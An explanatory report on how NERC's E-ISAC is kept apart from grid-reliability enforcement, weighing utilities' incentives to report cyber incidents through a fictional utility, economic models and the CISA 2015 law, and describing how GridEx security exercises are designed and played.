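The example of a fictional utility, Pine River Electric, shows how these rules fit together. In January, a software company releases a fix for a flaw in its remote-access servers, but Pine River doesn't install it. In June, an intruder exploits the flaw to enter a server on Pine River's business network, and engineers cut off his access the same day. While checking other machines, they find that the fix is also missing from a server in the control center, where a mandatory standard required Pine River to deal with it months earlier. The intruder never reached that server, and no rule requires Pine River to report the intrusion.

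That evening, Pine River's security manager calls the E-ISAC. She describes the break-in, gives the internet address it came from, and mentions the unpatched server in the control center. She tells no other part of NERC and no government agency. Everything she said is attributed Protected Information.

The E-ISAC can use most of this information. Analysts can warn other utilities that someone is exploiting the flaw and urge them to install the fix, without naming Pine River. They can tell the Bulk Power System Awareness department that an unnamed utility has had a break-in. Some months later, if several companies have made similar reports, they can tell standards staff that utilities are often slow to patch remote-access servers.

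Enforcement staff are not allowed to receive the manager's account or ask an analyst which company prompted the warning. But if the E-ISAC publishes the warning, enforcement staff can read it. They might then decide to examine patching more closely in every audit that year, which the 2020 Code does not prohibit. Pine River's report would then have made an inspection of its own servers more likely, but only by as much as it did for every other utility.

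Pine River can still be punished for the violation itself. If auditors ask for its patching records in September, they will see that the control center server went without the fix for months. Because they found this through compliance monitoring, it isn't Protected Information, and having told the E-ISAC in June is no defense. If Pine River admitted the violation to its Regional Entity before the audit, it would lose protection for the facts in that admission, but probably not for the rest of what it told the E-ISAC, such as the intruder's address.

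The auditors might also ask Pine River for its whole file on the June break-in, including its notes of the call to the E-ISAC. The Code does not make clear whether this is allowed. Enforcement staff must not seek Protected Information, and the 2020 text makes no exception for requests to the utility itself. But information that auditors discover through compliance monitoring is not Protected Information, so they could argue that the notes lose their protection once auditors find them.

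If the intruder instead reached the control center server and tampered with the systems that run the grid, Pine River would have to file a CIP-008 report explaining, as far as it knows, how he got in. An accurate report would say that he used a flaw for which a fix had been available since January. Anyone who knows the standards would recognise that as a probable violation.

This mandatory report is not Protected Information. NERC has told FERC that the E-ISAC may share CIP-008 reports with standards staff. It is less clear whether E-ISAC staff may give one to enforcement staff. The Code's restrictions on Protected Information do not prevent it, but the 2013 policy forbids E-ISAC staff to pass on possible violations they learn of through their work, and it contains no exception for mandatory reports. A utility would be unwise to rely on the policy to keep a report from enforcement staff.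 Auditors can in any case ask a utility to show that it complied with CIP-008, and the report is the natural evidence.

The Code may still protect part of Pine River's call to the E-ISAC. Suppose the manager also said she suspected a particular contractor of sharing a password, a detail the mandatory report did not require. The Code would cover her suspicion if Pine River had told nobody else in NERC or the government. Companies therefore have a reason to keep mandatory reports brief and save franker observations for calls to the E-ISAC.

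| What Pine River tells the E-ISAC | If the report is voluntary | If CIP-008 also requires a report |
|---|---|---|
| Pine River's name and the fact of the break-in | Protected | Unprotected |
| How the intruder got in | Protected | Unprotected |
| The missing fix in the control center | Protected, but auditors can find it for themselves | Unprotected if it explains how the intruder got in |
| A suspicion about a contractor that the mandatory report need not mention | Protected | Still protected, unless Pine River also tells another NERC department or the government |

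### Where the protection runs out

Pine River loses most of its protection when the intrusion becomes serious, because the Code excludes mandatory reports. The Code is therefore weakest for the incidents that other utilities most need to understand. NERC reasonably answers that nobody could enforce a duty to report if the enforcers were forbidden to look at the reports. But widening that duty also reduces how many reports are protected. When FERC extended CIP-008 to attempted intrusions, it made some voluntary, protected reports mandatory and unprotected. Few reports followed, so the practical loss was probably small. An AI reporting center could face the same problem if legislators later made some of its voluntary reports mandatory.

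The 2020 version of the Code also allows NERC employees to share attributed reports with outsiders, and even with enforcement staff, if the law requires it and the General Counsel so advises. NERC needs this exception because an internal policy cannot exempt it from a court order. A utility's confidence in the E-ISAC therefore depends partly on what courts and government agencies can demand, which the Code does not specify.

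FERC can also change what information leaves the E-ISAC. In January 2021 it told NERC to add a rule that FERC must receive every All-Points Bulletin by the time the E-ISAC issues it. The demand was modest because bulletins are meant for wide distribution and should not identify the utilities that supplied the information. But FERC can open its own penalty cases, and the Code, which restricts the staff of NERC and the Regional Entities, does not cover FERC's staff.

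NERC's chief executive may see attributed reports, although he also heads the organisation that imposes penalties. NERC said in its 2020 filing that he has this access in order to oversee the E-ISAC. The Code allows the General Counsel to see attributed reports "for the sole purpose of providing legal advice", but the 2020 version puts no such limit on the chief executive. He is also not part of the compliance departments whose staff may not seek Protected Information.

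He is not allowed to pass on what he learns. But if he reads Pine River's account in June and a penalty against Pine River comes up for discussion the next year, he will still know what he read. His access is still defensible, because the E-ISAC is part of NERC and somebody has to be accountable for how well it works. It would be easier to defend if the Code required him to stay out of any penalty case involving a company whose report he had read, but the 2020 version has no such rule.

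The General Counsel's roles can conflict. He or she is allowed to read attributed reports, answers questions about what the Code means, advises on whether the law requires a disclosure, and investigates alleged breaches. The General Counsel also represents NERC as a whole, including its enforcement program. If a utility complained that its report had reached an auditor, the chief lawyer of the organisation it was accusing would investigate, so the utility might reasonably prefer an outside investigator.

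An Oversight Team monitors how NERC applies the Code. In 2020, its members were the chief executive, the General Counsel, the heads of the E-ISAC and the Bulk Power System Awareness department, and the director of internal audit. The 2023 version gives a seat to the officer responsible for compliance assurance, the part of NERC that supervises the Regional Entities' compliance work and trains auditors. The 2020 Code counts compliance assurance personnel as enforcement staff, who must not see the reports. An officer from the excluded group therefore helps oversee the rules that exclude it.

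There may be a good reason for this. Once NERC had extended the Code to the Regional Entities, it needed someone with authority over their auditors to make them follow it. The team can also check training records and procedures without reading any utility's report. Investigating a suspected leak would be harder, because the team might need to know what had leaked. It would be safest for the compliance assurance officer to leave the room during such discussions. Adding a utility representative to the team would also help, since everyone on the 2020 team was a NERC insider.

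The Code may also be too strict in an emergency. The 2012 draft policy let the center's staff disclose an imminent threat to the grid, but the 2020 Code has no such exception, and its summary of the 2013 policy does not mention one. If a report revealed that an intruder was about to shut down a particular substation, E-ISAC staff could ask the utility for permission to warn its neighbours, and they could tell the chief executive and the General Counsel. Without permission or a Coordinating Council policy covering the case, they could give the Bulk Power System Awareness department only an unattributed version of the report, without the substation's location, which the neighbouring grid operators would need most.

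## Whether the separation makes utilities more candid

A utility that reports an intrusion to the E-ISAC takes a risk, and its report usually helps other utilities more than it helps the utility itself. The separation reduces part of that risk. Whether this makes utilities more candid depends on how large the other risks are and whether the utilities' lawyers trust NERC to keep its promise.

### What a utility gains and risks

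A self-interested utility will make a voluntary report if

b > c + pL

In this expression, b is the utility's own benefit from reporting and c is the cost of preparing the report, including a lawyer's time. L is the loss the utility would suffer if the report exposed it to some harm, and p is the chance that this happens. A report can create several kinds of exposure, each with its own p and L, so pL stands for the sum across all of them.

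Take Pine River Electric again, with invented figures. Suppose the E-ISAC's help in understanding the break-in is worth $20,000 to the company.

| Expected cost of reporting | Without the separation | With the separation |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the report | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| NERC penalty of $400,000 | 5% chance: $20,000 | 0.25% chance: $1,000 |
| Lawsuit costing $1 million | 0.5% chance: $5,000 | $5,000 |
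| Damage to reputation costing $300,000 | 1% chance: $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Action by another regulator costing $200,000 | 1% chance: $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $35,000 | $16,000 |

Without the separation, Pine River keeps quiet. With it, the company reports and comes out $4,000 ahead.

The separation affects only the chance that a report leads to a NERC penalty, not the size of the penalty or the last three risks in the table. The 2014 study that Roll Call described found that companies also feared giving away proprietary information, another risk the separation doesn't affect.

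These other risks can easily decide whether a company reports. If the intruder had copied customers' records, Pine River's lawyer might put the chance of a lawsuit that draws on the report at 1.5 per cent. The total would then be $26,000, and the company would not report. A perfect separation, with no chance of a leak to enforcement staff, would only lower the total to $25,000.

The percentages are also the utility's own estimates. Even if NERC has never leaked a report, a lawyer who puts the chance of a NERC penalty at 2 per cent will count it as an $8,000 cost, which raises the original total to $23,000. Lawyers have a reason to be pessimistic, because an executive is more likely to blame them for a report that led to a penalty than for a failure to warn other utilities.

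### Free-riding

The other difficulty is that b is often small. Most of the value of Pine River's report goes to other utilities, and Pine River will receive their warnings whether or not it sends any of its own.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, studied this problem with a model of two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. Spending reduces a firm's chance of a breach, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The chance also falls if the other firm spends money and shares some of what it has learned. A breach costs each firm a fixed amount, and neither firm profits from the other's breach. Sharing has no direct cost in this model, so the model omits everything on the right-hand side of the inequality above.

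In the simplest version, information from the other firm is a perfect substitute for a firm's own spending. If each firm would spend $90,000 alone, and an agreement makes each share half of what its spending produces, each will now spend $60,000 and receive another $30,000 worth of security from its partner. Both are as secure as before and spend a third less.

But each firm can do better by breaking the agreement. If the first firm stops sharing, the second gets no help and goes back to spending $90,000. Half of that spending still benefits the first firm, which now needs to spend only $45,000, or $15,000 less than under the agreement. The second firm no longer gains anything by sharing, and if it stops too, both are back to spending $90,000. Gordon and colleagues concluded that if firms can choose how much to share, and nobody rewards them for it, the only equilibrium is for neither to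 share anything.

They also found that sharing can make firms less secure. In one of their numerical examples, a firm that receives information cuts its security spending so much that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm is still better off, because it saves more on security than it loses from the extra risk. The outcome is worse when the firm is a utility, because its customers bear much of the cost of a blackout, but mandatory security standards limit how far a utility can cut back.

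As a remedy, the paper proposes that the sharing organisation charge each firm for the other's actual losses from breaches, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses the other would expect if both firms shared information and spent on security as they should. Each firm would then treat its partner's losses as its own. This works in theory, but the organisation would have to verify every loss and know how each member's spending affects its risk. The E-ISAC also seems unlikely to bill one utility for another's breach.

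Utilities do share some information, so the model's prediction is too pessimistic for them. One likely reason is that their lines are connected. When one utility loses a substation, its neighbour may have to deal with the consequences within seconds, whereas a firm in the model has no stake in whether its partner suffers a breach.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by including customers in their model. Two firms sell similar products. They first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. Sharing lowers the other firm's security costs and can make customers more confident in both firms' products. It also has "leakage costs", such as lost sales if news of a breach gets out. When one firm shares more, the other has more reason to share and invest,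 partly because both can then compete less fiercely on price.

The effect is stronger for larger firms and in more competitive industries. This implies a weaker effect in the electricity industry, where most households cannot choose who owns the wires to their home. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, local monopolies are a limiting case in which the benefit from softer price competition disappears. Their finding on size also suggests that small utilities have the least reason to share.

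Companies may also fear that the information they share will leak to third parties other than regulators. Gal-Or and Ghose mention Next Generation Software Services, which cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored center for reporting security flaws. The company claimed that CERT had passed its information to third parties, including potential competitors. A utility could fear the same from the E-ISAC even if NERC had no power to punish anyone.

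Neither model includes a regulator, but both suggest that utilities would share too little even if they trusted the separation completely. The separation removes one reason to withhold information but doesn't give utilities a reason to share it. NERC's mandatory charges prevent utilities from free-riding on the center's funding, but not from using other companies' information without contributing their own. Services that a utility gets only by reporting, such as the comparison with its peers that the E-ISAC gives to companies reporting in bulk, probably do more to encourage contributions.

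### What lawyers and utilities have said

The best-known evidence that utilities withhold information comes from interviews for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0 report *Revising Public-Private Collaboration to Protect U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (Brooks, Fixler and Montgomery, 2023). Interviewees said that company lawyers "on occasion" advised withholding "certain information" because of the center's position inside NERC.

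This evidence is credible but limited. "Certain information" could mean the full account of a break-in or only the name of the employee who caused it, and a company can ignore its lawyers' advice. According to the same report, industry experts consider the E-ISAC one of the best centers of its kind, so whatever companies withhold on legal advice has not made it useless.

Brooks and colleagues made twelve recommendations, none of which would deal with this problem. The closest is an online platform where government and industry would share cyber threat data and the data's owners would control who could see it. They also wanted the White House to decide whether a sector's regulator and its federal security partner should be the same body. This is much like asking whether the E-ISAC belongs inside NERC, but they took no position on it.

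NERC replied in Utility Dive that the separation had worked "effectively and without fail", and a spokesperson pointed to the Code of Conduct, the separation of staff and a firewall between computer networks. Even if NERC is right that reports do not reach enforcement staff, that does not answer the interviewees, who said lawyers worry that reports might. NERC would also have trouble proving its claim, since the E-ISAC's log would not capture an improper conversation.

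Two outside specialists disagreed about how serious the problem was. Ron Fabela of the security firm Xona Systems called it a common concern that often hinders open sharing. Tom Alrich, a security consultant, thought it was overblown. He noted that NERC had built "a literal wall" through its Washington office to keep the E-ISAC apart from the reliability staff, and that this had not reassured the lawyers. If Alrich is right, more separation won't help much, because the lawyers' estimate of the risk doesn't depend on how well NERC guards the reports.

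Five years earlier, in January 2018, the E-ISAC had tried persuasion, inviting security staff from members of the Large Public Power Council, a group of big community-owned utilities, to visit its headquarters as part of a pilot program. Sobczak (2018) reported in the E&E News article *Grid monitor gambles on more utility information-sharing* that one aim was to calm fears that the center passed sensitive information to the rest of NERC. Visitors could see the locked doors and separate computer networks that divided the two.

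Kenneth Carnes, head of information security at the New York Power Authority, said he was on board and expected an "open dialogue" with the center. Michael Fish of the Salt River Project, a large Arizona utility, said he personally had no "trust issues" but thought others would be more comfortable sharing once they understood the separation.

Showing people the locked doors is a sensible way to change their estimate of the risk, but these comments are weak evidence that it worked. Both men came from utilities that had agreed to take part, and both described what they expected, not reports their companies had since made. They were also security managers, while the people who most needed to see the locked doors were probably their companies' lawyers.

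Patrick Miller, a consultant at Archer Energy Solutions, was much less impressed. He told Sobczak that "what's volunteered is very little" and that the center needed a complete overhaul. Even so, he thought the E-ISAC probably had a better view of the grid's cybersecurity than any US agency.

### Why the number of reports cannot settle it

The number of reports the E-ISAC receives is not enough to judge whether the separation makes utilities more candid, because it also depends on how many attacks take place and how many of them utilities notice. Suppose utilities notice 1,000 incidents one year and report 30 per cent of them, then notice 1,500 the next year and report 20 per cent. The center receives 300 reports both times, although utilities have become much less candid.

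Counts from different agencies are no easier to interpret, because the agencies were counting different things. Sobczak found that FERC had seen no cyber incidents on the US grid in the previous two years and that the Department of Energy had recorded eight since 2015, while the Department of Homeland Security counted dozens in the energy sector every year. FERC's figure reflected a narrow reporting rule that FERC widened later that year, and Homeland Security's covered the whole energy sector. Homeland Security promised to keep companies anonymous and to protect their information from freedom of information requests, but its higher count doesn't show that these promises made companies more candid.

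The best test would compare the E-ISAC with an identical center outside NERC, but no such center exists. Other industries' centers are poor substitutes because they face different attackers and most charge for membership. Comparing the years before and after the Code of Conduct took effect in 2014 would not help much either, because other changes since then could also have brought in more reports. The E-ISAC has rebuilt its portal, and in 2018 its budget rose by 18 per cent to $21.9 million and it planned to more than double its staff within five years.

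CRISP might allow a better test, because its sensors detect some intrusions whether or not anyone reports them. The E-ISAC could check what share of the confirmed cases the affected companies also reported voluntarily. This would still be imperfect, since a company may not bother to report something it thinks the E-ISAC has already seen. It would also help to look at what reports contain. The separation exists mainly to encourage candid admissions, such as a utility saying it forgot to install a security fix, and a report that only passes on an attacker's internet address reveals very little about the utility.

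The separation probably makes some utilities more candid, since they would have good reason to fear a center that shared its files with auditors. It removes that risk with few drawbacks. But fear of enforcement persisted in 2018 and 2023, years after NERC adopted the Code, and none of this evidence shows how much greater the fear would have been without the Code.

### Moving the center out of NERC

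Miller proposed taking the E-ISAC out of NERC altogether. He suggested copying the Federal Aviation Administration's confidential reporting system. NASA manages that system, so the people who receive the reports do not work for the aviation regulator.

How much independence would help depends on how far utilities trust the present arrangement. In the table above, the separation has already reduced the expected cost of a NERC penalty to $1,000, so independence could save Pine River only that much. For the lawyer who puts the risk at $8,000, independence could reduce the total from $23,000 to $15,000 and change the decision. The case for independence therefore depends on how many utilities have lawyers who see the risk this way, which we can't determine from the Solarium interviews.

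Independence would leave most of the other risks unchanged. Courts could still order an independent center to hand over documents, auditors could still read the warnings it published, and customers could still sue.

It would also deprive the center of funding and working relationships, as the Solarium report warned. Most other centers, including the one for oil and natural gas, charge their members, and a fee would drive away some of the small utilities that now belong for free. Legislators could replace the lost funding by requiring utilities to keep paying the same charges, but to the new center. The relationships would be harder to rebuild. E-ISAC analysts work closely with the department that issues NERC Alerts and meet regularly with the people who write security standards, and an outside organisation would have to negotiate these arrangements from scratch.

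Fabela suggested CISA as a new host, although he warned that federal agencies lag behind the private sector in this kind of work. CISA has the advantage of not regulating utilities, but a 2022 law will require companies in critical sectors to report cyberattacks to it within 72 hours. Once CISA has to enforce that duty, lawyers may start to treat it as they now treat NERC. CISA has also been issuing fewer alerts, according to Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. In October 2026, he blamed the decline on reduced staff and funding.

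NERC is probably right to keep the E-ISAC, because moving it would certainly cause disruption and the evidence for a benefit is anecdotal. An industry setting up its first center has no existing funding or relationships to lose, so it could make the center independent with much less disruption. It would also never have to persuade anyone that the center was sufficiently separated from enforcement staff.

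### Protecting reports by law

Unlike NERC's Code, a law can bind courts and government agencies. One such US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, allows companies to voluntarily share information on cyber threats with the federal government and with one another, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) explains. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the act protects companies that do so from liability, including under antitrust law. Antitrust liability was one of the two fears that NERC's president described to the Senate in 2002.

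The other concern was that information given to the government might become public. The Act exempts shared information from disclosure under freedom of information law, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* notes, and a company that shares a document keeps any right it had to withhold it from an opponent in court. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* adds that there are safeguards on how regulators use the information.

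The Act therefore addresses some of the risks that the separation does not. Customers can still sue Pine River over the break-in, because the Act limits liability only for sharing information, but they may find it harder to obtain what the company told the government. If this cut the chance of a lawsuit that draws on the report from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent, the expected cost of reporting would fall from $26,000 to $16,000, and Pine River would report.

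The protection covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An attacker's internet address clearly qualifies as an indicator. A manager's explanation of why nobody had patched a server for five months qualifies less clearly, though other utilities might learn more from it. The Act does not protect reports of gunfire at a substation, because they do not concern cyber threats.

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, which expired on 30 September 2025 during a government shutdown. On 12 November Congress renewed it until 30 January 2026, after which it lapsed again for several days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the next renewal on 3 February and that it was retroactive to the original expiry date.

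The first lapse was an accidental test of how much legal protection matters. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies' ability to exchange threat information "may collapse" without the Act's explicit authorizations. Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) found that sharing continued, although companies had to reassess their legal risks. Daniel told Roll Call a year later that he had not seen "too much change".

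On the first day of the lapse, NERC's *Statement on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) described the E-ISAC's work as "business as usual" because the center is a private entity. NERC acknowledged that the Act had protected utilities when they shared information with the government. The statement was a little too reassuring, since the Act also protects companies that share with one another. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025), the November renewal resolved ambiguities about companies' participation in information sharing centers, which implies that utilities had some reason for doubt during the lapse.

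The lapse is only weak evidence that legal protection makes little difference, because it lasted just six weeks and many companies probably expected Congress to renew the Act. They also had working arrangements that they would not want to dismantle for a few weeks. Organisations that had not yet started to share are more informative, and Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged some of them from starting. A new center might therefore struggle to attract members during a gap in the law, even though an established one can apparently survive it.

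Congress keeps renewing the Act for short periods. Its protections now run until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A long renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants the law to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, an issue unrelated to electricity. On 8 December, House members introduced a spending bill that would extend the Act again and fund the government through 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Paul is due to lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027, which may make a longer renewal easier. Until then,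 a utility's lawyer advising on a report that might matter in court years from now can't know whether the Act will still be in force in the spring.

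## How a GridEx exercise is designed and played

Local planners adapt the E-ISAC's scenario for their own organisation, and everyone plays on the same two days. Each organisation watches its own staff make mistakes and decides what to tell anyone else. GridEx therefore mostly avoids a problem with reporting a break-in to the E-ISAC, which requires a utility to trust NERC with an account of its own mistakes.

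The first exercise, in 2011, dealt only with cyberattacks. Jesse Sythe, who manages GridEx for the E-ISAC, described how it has grown since in ArmorText's *From Simulation to Application*, a podcast interview recorded before the 2025 exercise. The E-ISAC added physical attacks in 2013 and their effects on grid operations in the next exercise. Since the fourth, in 2017, it has encouraged organisations to involve all their departments, along with police, government agencies and companies in other industries. GridEx is meant to test how teams work together, while many utilities also run narrower drills in which a single team practises a single task.

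### Writing the scenario

The E-ISAC sets broad objectives. SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025* (2025), a registration page from a cybersecurity training company, lists six for the most recent exercise. Organisations were to check their plans for incidents, crises and mutual assistance, respond to cyber and physical threats, and coordinate with neighbouring grid companies, governments, suppliers, and the gas, telecommunications and water industries. They were also to document which means of communication would remain if their main system and then its backups failed. None of the objectives has a pass mark, so an organisation can meet them all and still handle the attack badly.

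To write the scenario, Sythe recruits volunteers from the industry and the national laboratories. For recent exercises he has also brought in teams from every reliability coordinator in North America. These organisations oversee the high-voltage grid across a whole region and can see problems that individual utilities can't. He asks the volunteers what worries them most now and what they expect to worry about in three, five or ten years, and works as many of their answers as he can into the scenario.

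Players follow the story through injects, which are simulated events or messages such as an alarm on a screen, a call from a reporter or an e-mail from the police. Sythe said almost every inject in the 2025 exercise was copied from a real event or strongly inspired by one and made slightly worse. Some of the events happened overseas or in other industries. For some injects, the E-ISAC refers planners to the post on its members' portal that describes the original event, so the reports utilities submit also help make the exercise more convincing.

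Sythe is often asked whether the scenarios are realistic, and he answers, "Absolutely, yes." The individual parts are, but the scenarios as a whole are less clearly so, because by his own account the designers add funding and coordination, which real attacks on the North American grid have mostly lacked. Manny Cancel, who led the E-ISAC during the 2023 exercise, made a similar point in Security Management's *Mass Emergency Planning Exercise Tests Resilience to Coordinated Converged Attacks* (2024). He said North American companies see few attacks that deliberately combine physical and digital methods, but that such attacks do occur in wars, including the one in Ukraine. The scenarios are therefore best understood as examples of what a hostile government might do, rather than as a guide to what a utility should expect in an ordinary year.

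### From the master list to one utility's exercise

The E-ISAC sends local planners the story and a Master Scenario Event List, a timed list of scripted events, called injects, which they use to build their own exercise. Suppose the list includes gunfire at a substation at 10 a.m. A planner at the fictional Pine River Electric would choose one of the company's own substations, preferably one whose loss would cause trouble. She would work out which alarms the control room would see and write a script for a colleague who will phone in as the county sheriff. She would also note what she expects the players to do, such as keeping repair crews away until the police have secured the site. She can leave out any inject that involves an attack on a kind of equipment Pine River doesn't have.

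Minnkota Power Cooperative, which supplies smaller cooperatives in North Dakota and Minnesota, started this work in January for the November 2025 exercise. *Controlled chaos* (Fladhammer, 2025) describes how the cooperative's planners asked specialists from around the company to fill in the technical details. During the exercise, co-organiser Theresa Allard sent the injects to more than 100 players. She wanted them to feel some pressure and admitted that "it's hard to get it exactly right".

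Because of this division of labour, the E-ISAC doesn't need to know much about any participant. To write a good exercise for Pine River centrally, it would have to learn which substations matter most, who answers the phone at night and where the emergency plan is weakest. Doing this for hundreds of utilities would take an enormous amount of work, and the resulting file would be very useful to an attacker. Local planners already know this information and can keep it to themselves. NERC counted more than 700 such planners in the 2021 exercise.

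### Keeping neighbours in the same story

When utilities on a connected grid plan their exercises locally, their scenarios can conflict. If Pine River's planner simulates the destruction of a line that runs to the next utility, the line also has to be out of service in that utility's exercise, or the two control rooms will be working with different versions of the grid. Reliability coordinators solve much of this problem by planning for their regions.

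PJM, which coordinates the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, asked each participant in its region to write one to three injects, then met with each participant individually to discuss the injects. *GridEx VIII Update* (Figuli, 2025) gives the schedule.

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 May | Kick-off meeting with state agencies and the owners of power lines and power plants |
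| 30 June | Participants decide how they will play, for example on a simulator or as a discussion |
| July and August | PJM discusses each participant's injects |
| 4 September | PJM's date for the snapshot used in the grid simulation |
| 5 September | Deadline for injects |
| 30 September | No more changes to injects |
| 16 October | Scenario walk-through with the owners of lines and plants |
| 30 October | Final planning meeting |
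| 3 and 10 November | Tests of the phones and the notification system |
| 18 and 19 November | Exercise, from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. each day |

All the planners also met on the last Thursday of each month. The freeze on injects came seven weeks before the exercise, which left time to find contradictions between the companies' stories. Without the freeze, a late idea from one utility could force its neighbours to change their plans.

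The E-ISAC still has some role during play. According to SANS, a control cell near Washington manages the distributed play, monitors it and gathers lessons. But it doesn't direct what happens inside each company. At Minnkota, Allard decided when to send the next inject, and she could see the players.

Under this arrangement, the E-ISAC can't watch each utility's staff respond, so it depends on participants to report what went wrong. Local planners choose how hard the exercise will be, run it, and help judge their colleagues' performance afterwards, roles that an independent assessor would normally keep separate. A planner who wants the two days to go smoothly can leave out the injects most likely to embarrass management, and the E-ISAC won't know. The E-ISAC can learn from honest participants, but it has no good way to compare one utility's readiness with another's.

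This tradeoff is probably worthwhile. If the E-ISAC sent observers to every control room, some companies would play more cautiously or stay away, for the same reasons that they are wary of reporting real incidents. A utility most needs to discover its worst failures, and it is more likely to look for them if it controls who finds out.

### GridEx VII: two days of attacks

"We actually do try to break the grid," Cancel told Security Management about the November 2023 exercise. Its distributed play had five moves, numbered 0 to 4, running from the first warnings of trouble to the recovery a week after the attacks.

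Move 0 consisted of early warnings, before any customer had lost power. Players had to decide whether a few odd signs deserved attention. This tested the ordinary information sharing that the E-ISAC exists to support, because someone at the utility had to read a warning, connect it to something on the company's own network, and tell colleagues and the E-ISAC before the evidence was complete.

The next three moves covered the attack. Cyberattacks disrupted communications and reduced the power that plants could generate. With the grid already weakened, gunmen fired at critical parts of transformers in several substations, and a large area lost electricity. A utility normally has one team for computer intrusions and another for physical security, each with its own plan. In the exercise, the two teams had to recognise that they were dealing with a single campaign while communications between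 them were failing.

The attackers then flooded the companies' virtual private networks with traffic, so staff working from home could reach internal systems only intermittently or not at all. False stories spread on social media, and local officials and the public pressed the utilities to start restoring power. Players in communications departments now had as much to do as the engineers. They had to make statements before they knew much, and any mistake could feed the rumours.

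A second wave of attacks targeted the recovery. A vehicle bomb exploded at a telecommunications site. Protesters, angry about the outages and misled by the false stories, harassed utility workers. Explosives then went off where companies had stored and assembled spare equipment, destroying some of what they needed for repairs.

These events contradict the assumptions behind a typical storm plan. Utilities respond very well to storms by bringing in crews from other states, gathering equipment at staging areas and starting work as soon as the wind drops. In a deliberate attack, the staging area can become a target. A player who followed the storm plan in 2023 and put all the spare transformers in one yard would have made the attackers' job easier. Sythe told ArmorText that people often expect the cooperation with government they have built up through storms to work equally well in a deliberate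 attack, and that successive exercises have proved them wrong.

Move 4 jumped ahead a week. The immediate danger had passed, but supplies around the world had run short, and so had diesel. Repair trucks run on diesel, as do the emergency generators at hospitals and telephone exchanges, so a utility that wants more of it competes with the customers it is trying to reconnect. This last move tested whether companies had planned for a long response, because a plan that works for 48 hours may depend on staff going without sleep and suppliers delivering on schedule.

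Two days is a short time for all this, and Cancel conceded that the exercise "can be overwhelming". An exercise this severe helps a utility find where its plan fails, but it is less useful for testing how well the utility would handle a single intrusion on an otherwise normal day, which is much more likely to happen. That is one reason utilities still need their own narrower drills.

### GridEx VII: the executives' day

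The executive tabletop has a different scenario from distributed play, and participants talk through the attack without operating any equipment. The 2023 tabletop had four acts, and its participants included law enforcement representatives as well as executives and officials from the United States and Canada.

The scenario opened with a compromise of the software that carries data between control centers. Grid operators use a common standard, the Inter-Control Center Communications Protocol, to send one another measurements, such as how heavily loaded a line is in the next state. Once someone has tampered with the software, operators can't be sure the measurements are accurate. Disconnecting the link would protect an operator's own systems but leave its neighbours with less information. Operators could read the figures out over the telephone instead, but the scenario also degraded communications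 across large parts of the United States. The executives had to consider who could decide to cut the links and how to tell everyone else.

A coordinated physical and digital attack then hit substations in Louisiana and Texas. It damaged high-voltage transformers, circuit breakers, and the devices that let a control center monitor and operate equipment remotely. The resulting blackouts disrupted several natural gas hubs of national importance. Many power plants burn gas, and parts of the gas system need electricity, so an outage at a hub can make the power shortage worse. A utility deciding on its own might reconnect the most customers first, while a federal official might want to restore the gas hub first because it supplies plants and homes several states away. In this act, utilities and federal officials discussed these priorities together.

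The third act turned to the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinates the grid across much of the middle of the continent. Someone had defaced its website, criminals had sent a ransom demand, its backup systems seemed to be corrupted, and it could not reach an IT employee it badly needed. Each problem would be manageable by itself, but together they raised the question of whether MISO could still do its job, and what the utilities that depend on it should do if it couldn't. The missing employee is a good detail to include, because many organisations have a system that only one person really understands, and few have recorded that as a risk.

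The tabletop scenario ended a month after the simulated attack, with repairs still under way. Utilities keep some spares, but large transformers are often built to order and are hard to move. Executives had to think about who should get scarce equipment when several companies needed it and their suppliers had contracts with other customers.

Most of these decisions involve money, other companies, or powers that only a government has. Discussing them takes little effort and can show that two people each believe the other is in charge. The weakness of a discussion is that saying "we would call the Department of Energy" is much easier than reaching the right person when the phones don't work.

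### GridEx VIII: a World Cup, a heat wave and drones

The eighth exercise took place in 2025, with distributed play on 18 and 19 November and the tabletop on 20 November. The adversary was an invented hostile state called Crimsonia. According to Fladhammer, it released malware called Icy Gunk and Group Think, spread misinformation and organised physical attacks across the country. The scenario used the football World Cup, which North America was to host the next summer. The World Cup was a good choice because it had a fixed date and would have drawn worldwide attention to the host cities, so an attacker could have embarrassed the United States by blacking out only a small part of the country.

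PJM's version added wildfires and a heat wave before the attacks. Heat increases air conditioning use, which leaves the grid with less spare capacity when a substation fails. PJM also took away eDART, the software companies use to tell it which equipment is out of service. Coordinators had a similar problem in the 2003 blackout, when their shared database did not show that a line had failed.

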